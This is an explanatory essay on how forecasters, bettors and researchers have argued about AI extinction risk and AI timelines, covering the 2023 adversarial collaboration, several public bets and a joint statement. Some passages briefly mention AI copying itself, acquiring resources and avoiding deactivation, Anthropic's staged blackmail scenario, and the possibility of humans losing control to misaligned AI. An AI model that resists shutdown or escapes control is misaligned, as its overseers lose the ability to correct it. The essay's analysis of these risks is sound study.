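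### How the 2023 collaboration worked

The second project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes the study. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the researchers sought 11 people likely to put it above 10%. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

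The researchers created the gap between the two groups by leaving out everyone with views in the middle, so the results don't show how common either view is. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk for years, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. Still, a funder worried about AI would presumably have wanted the sceptics to become more concerned, and their views hardly changed.

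The work ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for their low forecasts.

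Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
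| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Discussion may have had little to do with the fall from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Only one mentioned learning something about the arguments, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The project had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so nobody can say how far the forecasts would have moved without them. With 11 people in each group, the median is also a single person's forecast.

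At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theory. Concerned participants listed much the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics summarised the concerned group's case about as well, naming the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. The evidence is only moderate because some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

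This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together to test their theories, but forecasters can't test predictions of human extinction that way.

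### Both groups expected powerful AI

The researchers also asked about "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Both groups therefore thought such AI was likely, which is a much stronger claim than that it is possible. The sceptics didn't need to be persuaded that the brain is a machine and that machines can therefore think, because they were already slightly more confident than the concerned participants that powerful AI would be built this century.

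If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, if powerful AI).

The final medians imply that the second factor was about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because the medians can come from different people. A proof that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 would raise the two forecasts only to those figures, and the concerned group's forecast would still be about 170 times as high as the sceptics'.

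The definition hides some disagreement. It covers only mental work, and several sceptics expected a long tail of important jobs to still need people after AI passed the 95% mark. Others thought robots would lag behind. The median sceptic also saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

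These doubts help to explain the widest difference in dates. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics apparently expected AI to outdo people at nearly all mental work for about 350 years before it displaced them.

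One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this question is hard to interpret because it doesn't specify whether people who follow the advice of loyal AI advisers have lost control, or how to classify a future in which humans gradually turn themselves into machines. The researchers also never asked directly when AI would become superintelligent, so we can't tell whether the sceptics doubted that this would happen soon or that it would give AI so much power.

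### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

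Take someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

People can expect to change their minds, but if they are consistent, the changes they expect average out to zero. A useful crux is therefore one that will probably move a forecast far up or down.

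The score, called the value of information, measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove. The uncertainty of a forecast p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. In the example, it is 0.811 before the answer is known and 0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%) = 0.769 on average afterwards. The answer removes 0.042, or about 5% of the uncertainty, while an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. When the researchers picked out each participant's own best question, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

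People expect to learn little from watching for an alarming event if they think it is improbable. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave such incidents only about a 0.25% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1%.

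It is hard to know whether 5% is a poor score, because almost nobody has used this measure before. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied it in *Conditional Trees* to 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, but that was a sister project at the same institute.

### The best shared crux

A second score measured how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question that scored best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the typical pair, using names the researchers invented.

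| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if METR finds this | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael don't meet in the middle in either case. The finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only if 2030 passed without it, and then because Yael had relaxed. The researchers gave the finding a combined probability of 22%, between Yael's figure and Blake's, and concluded that the answer would on average shrink the gap to about 21.5 points, closing 5.35% of it. (Their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the percentages directly gives about 21.7.)

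This small narrowing appears only if the calculation gives weight to Blake's doubts about the finding. With Yael's probability, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as it is now. So when the pair disagree about the crux as well as the risk, the expected narrowing from resolving the crux depends on whose probability is used.

The wording could also cause disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it means for a model to avoid deactivation. The model might only have to rent space from several cloud companies, so that new copies start when one is shut down, or it might have to do something much harder, such as break into secured computing centres. Two people could agree on what METR had found and still disagree about whether it counted as avoiding deactivation.

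For most other questions, what mattered to one group meant little to the other. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, while the sceptics' median would stay at 0.10%. On average, the answer would leave a typical pair about 10% further apart. This needn't be blind loyalty, since people whose judgement one trusts usually have a reason for changing it. But it makes agreement harder when the two sides trust different people. (With so few participants, the researchers could be confident in the ranking of only a handful of questions.)

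News about what AI can do made surprisingly little difference to either group's estimate of the risk. One question asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and AI seems to have done so with the proofs of 2026. Yet the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' estimates were 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

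The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 forecasters thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk because it would mean people had kept control of very capable AI, and four saw no connection. So the forecasters could settle their dispute about growth and still disagree about what it meant for risk.

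### Demonstrations and long arguments

The sceptics put little trust in arguments with many steps. One of them, "Gus", objected to estimates based on "thought experiments not evidence". The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, as the answers to one question show. If there were a theoretical, in-principle solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%.

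A demonstration would do more to move the sceptics. If METR reported that models could copy themselves and resist deactivation, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. That is a large change for people who distrust theory, but the estimate would still be low, and they gave such a report a 1% chance.

The forecasters didn't regard every demonstration as informative either. The researchers asked about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the intermediate aims that Bostrom predicted, such as acquiring resources. These examples wouldn't have changed the median forecast in either group, and one concerned participant thought they were easy to produce. Staged tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario would probably meet the same objection.

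Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Both are facts about the past, but neither group could show that its own was the right comparison for AI. The two sides also used the same form of argument, with sceptics saying that extinction requires many things to go wrong and concerned participants saying that survival requires many things to go right.

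### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
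| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Over the whole period | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The two sides disagree partly about when AI will do terrible harm. One sceptic wrote that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. They also seem to disagree about which harms are likely. For the years before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse, giving this a 4% chance against the concerned group's 2%. Some of the agreement over a thousand years may therefore come from adding up different disasters. Many participants also stressed how uncertain their long-range forecasts were, and nobody has shown that forecasts for the year 3000 are at all reliable.

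### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to risk?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's review of these results, reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
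|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent tests, the experts' probabilities would fit the results about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the experts' real advantage is probably closer to their advantage on a single question, between two and four to one.

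Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Expecting little change made forecasts more accurate on those questions but less accurate on the AI questions.

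The Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest. This result counts against sceptics who cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to dismiss the danger, and against worried experts who think that being right about AI progress makes them right about extinction.

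There are good reasons not to expect accuracy on short-term questions to carry over to extinction risk. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on political and economic questions that closed within two years, which let them learn from their mistakes, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction. Someone who correctly predicts an AI's test score has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves, but the risk also depends on what goals AI systems have, whether people can control them and how governments respond. The sceptics and the concerned group already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, so an error about the speed of progress affects the sceptics' date of 2450 more directly than their 0.12% risk estimate.

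Near-term accuracy still matters. Several sceptics gave low figures partly because they thought 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, and faster progress weakens that reason. If AI arrives decades earlier than they assumed, people also have less time to build the safeguards the sceptics were counting on.

A reader who trusts the two groups equally might average their final forecasts, which gives about 10%. If the record up to 2030 made the concerned group seem four times as trustworthy as the sceptics, the weighted average would rise to 16%. If the record favoured the sceptics by the same ratio, the average would fall to 4%. A reader who gave the sceptics 95% of the weight would still put the risk at about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the 5% given to the concerned group. A reader would have to be almost sure that the concerned group is wrong to end up near 0.12%, and a few years of test scores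 can't justify that certainty.

More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project are also due to be resolved that year.

In the meantime, the Institute has started a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and size. Early on, the Institute revised its report after a reader found that it had misdescribed a question in which people predicted other people's judgements. In the panel's fifth round, from February 2026, the Institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own benchmark at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,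 the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint shows why it helps to read the exact question.

The panel surveys the same people repeatedly over three years, so it can show whether those who expected slow progress change their view of the danger after a year like 2026. The 2023 project lasted only eight weeks, and its participants could only guess how they would react.

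## What have public debates, bets and joint statements settled?

Most arguments about AI take place in public, without the pay, schedule or scoring of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects. These public arguments have settled some side questions, such as how much computing power progress would take, but not whether AI will suddenly become far more capable than people. How much an argument can settle depends largely on what participants commit to before the evidence comes in.

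### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky made very few predictions that anyone could score. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the exchange in a book of the same name. Both thought machine intelligence was possible and would probably arrive this century, but neither claimed to know the decade.

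Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what would happen next. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself and gets far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but across a whole economy of AIs and people who trade, so that no single project would leave the rest behind.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, reconstructs their predictions from about 700 pages of text. On each point, the reviewer asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by later events.

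| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Whom the review favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
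| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Good design can replace much of it | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| How many insights separate AI from human level? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Very many small ones | Hanson, less clearly |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. Yudkowsky's worst mistake was guessing that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that growth. Later evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky, since the growth rates in Astral Codex Ten's review of the biological anchors imply that better algorithms have contributed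 almost as much as bigger training runs since 2020. But researchers used enormous computers to find those algorithms.

The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games, which Yudkowsky counted as support for his view. Hanson replied that narrow tools had always been able to do that. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds of people or more.

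Hanson is ahead so far on whether progress would be local. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so neither was far ahead of the other. Anthropic also removed details of its progress from METR's report because they could help other developers, which would make little sense if its improvements worked only in its own models. Nobody has won the argument over whether progress would be sudden. Yudkowsky predicted a jump at some unspecified point in AI's development, so the absence of one by 2026 doesn't refute him.

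Without a record of specific predictions, people also misremember what they said. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing against Hanson that the human brain has no part for designing cars. He took the language model GPT-3 as confirmation that simple designs work across many fields. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

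When Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano in November 2021, they tried to find events on which they would give different odds. Christiano had taken over Hanson's role as the main defender of gradual change, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His test for gradual change was whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so the test can't resolve until the world economy grows faster than it ever has. Christiano gave sudden change about a one in three chance.

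They had trouble finding anything that would resolve sooner. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect either before the decisive period. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth before the end of the world, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before then.

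Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's figure was 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

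In place of money, they staked credibility. The standard way to score two forecasts is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano later softened this because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

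In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the company tested an experimental language model under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. People still weren't sure whether the result counted towards the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. In the discussion of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this difference the largest source of confusion. He eventually confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

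Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he had given only a 16% chance to something that happened. One commenter had said 30% at the time, and another thought that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. Christiano had given a 4% chance to another outcome, which did not happen. *hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth problem in 2025, though several AI systems got perfect scores a year later.

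The gold medal is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change is right only if gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a sudden jump as in one heading for gradual change. The sequence of results makes this doubtful. Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. AI solved five the next year and all six the year after, which is fast progress but not a jump from zero. Christiano had also warned that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

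The bet also didn't specify how the AI had to win. A former Olympiad contestant pointed out that in an easy year, such as 2015, a program with special tools for geometry and equations might score 35 points out of 42 without much general ability. Such a program would have won the bet for Yudkowsky, as OpenAI's general language model did.

### Ten tasks and a paper

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a noted sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid the problem of a single narrow test by choosing ten. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

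1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters;
2. do much the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
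7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. convert proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check.

The seventh, eighth and ninth tasks allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges has broad discretion, and can count a task as completed even if nobody has attempted it, provided AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that build on existing formal libraries, and the AI has to convert all 20 correctly.

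If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Both also promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. At these odds, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20/22, or 91%. Marcus only had to think his chance was above 9%, so his acceptance is almost no evidence of what he believes, and the terms include a warning against inferring it. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

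The bet is still open, with about a year to run. Even if AI can do the other seven tasks, Brundage needs a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery. The most obvious candidate for the discovery, which is the ninth task, is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Marcus argues that it required extensive guidance from Levent Alpöge and introduced no new techniques that he had heard of. If the judges agree, the proof fails the ninth task on both counts. It helps Brundage more on the tenth, because Claude and Alpöge put their own arguments into a form that a computer could check. One reader objected that the three prize-level tasks demand more than AGI does. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI had become as capable as most people.

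Litt made a bet of his own in March 2025, staking $750 against the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu's $250. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that he bet AI wouldn't, by 2030, produce papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, and in August he conceded. No AI had yet written such a paper, but OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten open problems, and Litt thought an AI would write one very soon.

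In Be Giant magazine's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt says he was wrong about both the date and what such a paper would show. He had assumed that an AI able to write one paper of that standard could write any of them. Instead, the models were doing high-quality work in a small part of mathematics, where vast knowledge made up for skills they still lacked. By the time he conceded, he no longer saw such a paper as a sign of general mathematical ability.

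### A list of agreements

In July 2025 people from both sides of the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both teams of authors with 11 points of agreement. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought the two teams together and written the first draft.

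Several of the points are about what to do. The authors agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they opposed giving AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only *AI 2027* forecasts one. These agreements are useful because they don't depend on who is right about how fast AI will progress.

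The agreements about the future depend on the term "strong AGI", which the joint statement defines as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted the second point, but this conceded only what would follow if their own view were wrong. They think a company can't build strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory, because the AI would need feedback from the real world, which takes time. If strong AGI came within a decade, their view would already have failed.

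Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with the *AI 2027* team is about what limits AI's progress. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the danger of testing cars on real roads, which kept companies from learning faster. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit is how much the machine learns from each hour of experience, and that this can improve. Watching today's cars probably can't settle the question, since both sides agree that today's AI learns inefficiently.

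The joint statement's authors thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and in 2026 METR did run short of tasks long enough to test the best models. They also expected that AI would probably still fail regularly at simple everyday tasks, and wrote that none of them would be very surprised if it couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. It is too early to judge that forecast, and it will be hard to judge even then, because they didn't say how often AI would have to fail.

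Their forecast about science is already in doubt. They expected that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". Six months after they made the forecast, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and larger results followed. Whether these results refute the forecast depends on what "independently" means. When an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, one mathematician cautioned that the search had taken real insight and more than a one-line prompt, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Alpöge chose the approach that led to the Riemann proof.

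The forecast may still come true if AI has to pick its own problems and work without human help. But if AI only has to find the decisive ideas, it has already done that in mathematics, more than two years before the date. The forecast could also have been about laboratory science. The two camps gave no rule for deciding, but they don't seem to have expected anything like what happened in 2026. Both linked new discoveries to strong AGI, and the discoveries came first. Opponents can share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that a forecast is right.

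Many other forecasters made a similar mistake. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July, and was still about 2035 just before Alpöge announced one.

The two sides also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, their colleague Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. These dates were two to four years later than those they had given in April 2025, so the agreement came when the people who expected fast progress had become more cautious. The mood soon changed. 80,000 Hours recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were rocking his profession two months later. Within a year Kokotajlo no longer accepted the forecast he had signed.

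### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed most about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50% and Erdil's is about 20%. Erdil himself said 10% to 20%, but for the next three years, which is a slightly longer period.

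Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly about the feedback loop in AI research. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would run far on a fixed stock of chips before fizzling out. Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research completely in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects the weaknesses of current AI, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

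Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that the difference between their numbers wasn't huge and that either one justifies serious preparation. A 20% chance of something that could transform the world within a few years is far above the level at which governments usually plan for disasters. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence.

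Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that people need a plan but disagreed about what it should be. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. Part of this disagreement is about how well AIs would treat people once AIs outnumbered and outthought them, though neither put a number on it. Today's AIs mostly seem nice, and the two disagreed about how much that shows about future ones.

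Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does what Erdil expects, that won't show which of them is right, because Kokotajlo presumably expects it too, though it would help Brundage with the fourth of his tasks. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, Kokotajlo will look less accurate, but he has said that full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029.

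### The price of a quick answer

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2029 can be scored by the method that Yudkowsky and Christiano used. If the explosion happens, a reader who trusted both men equally should trust Kokotajlo at least 2.5 times as much as Erdil. If it doesn't, the reader should trust Erdil at least 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo. Either result could settle more than a mathematics contest, because it would be about what the two men dispute. But if the explosion happens, the answer would come too late for anyone to prepare. The conversation also included no rule for deciding when an AI is more competent than every human expert.

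By contrast, the Olympiad bet had a date, two probabilities and an outcome that Christiano accepted, but it was only loosely related to how suddenly AI will improve. Questions that resolve soon tend to have this weakness, because people with very different views of the 2030s can expect nearly the same things next year. The joint statement reports finding exactly this in two days of searching, and the best shared crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration reduced the forecasters' disagreement only slightly.

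Precise predictions are still worth making, partly because they show where a forecast went wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted a $500 billion valuation in June, which the company reached around October. Lifland and Kokotajlo could therefore see that revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while the speed-up of AI research was behind it. The prediction "AI will transform the world soon" would have been too vague to show that difference.

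Writing down in advance what an outcome would mean also helps. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign people had named most often, and expects the same methods to make AI good at anything with a definite test, including AI research. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else, and recalls predicting in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Both men took the same proof as support for what they already believed. Three years before OpenAI's model won a gold medal, Christiano had published how much such a win would change his view, which left him much less room to explain it away.
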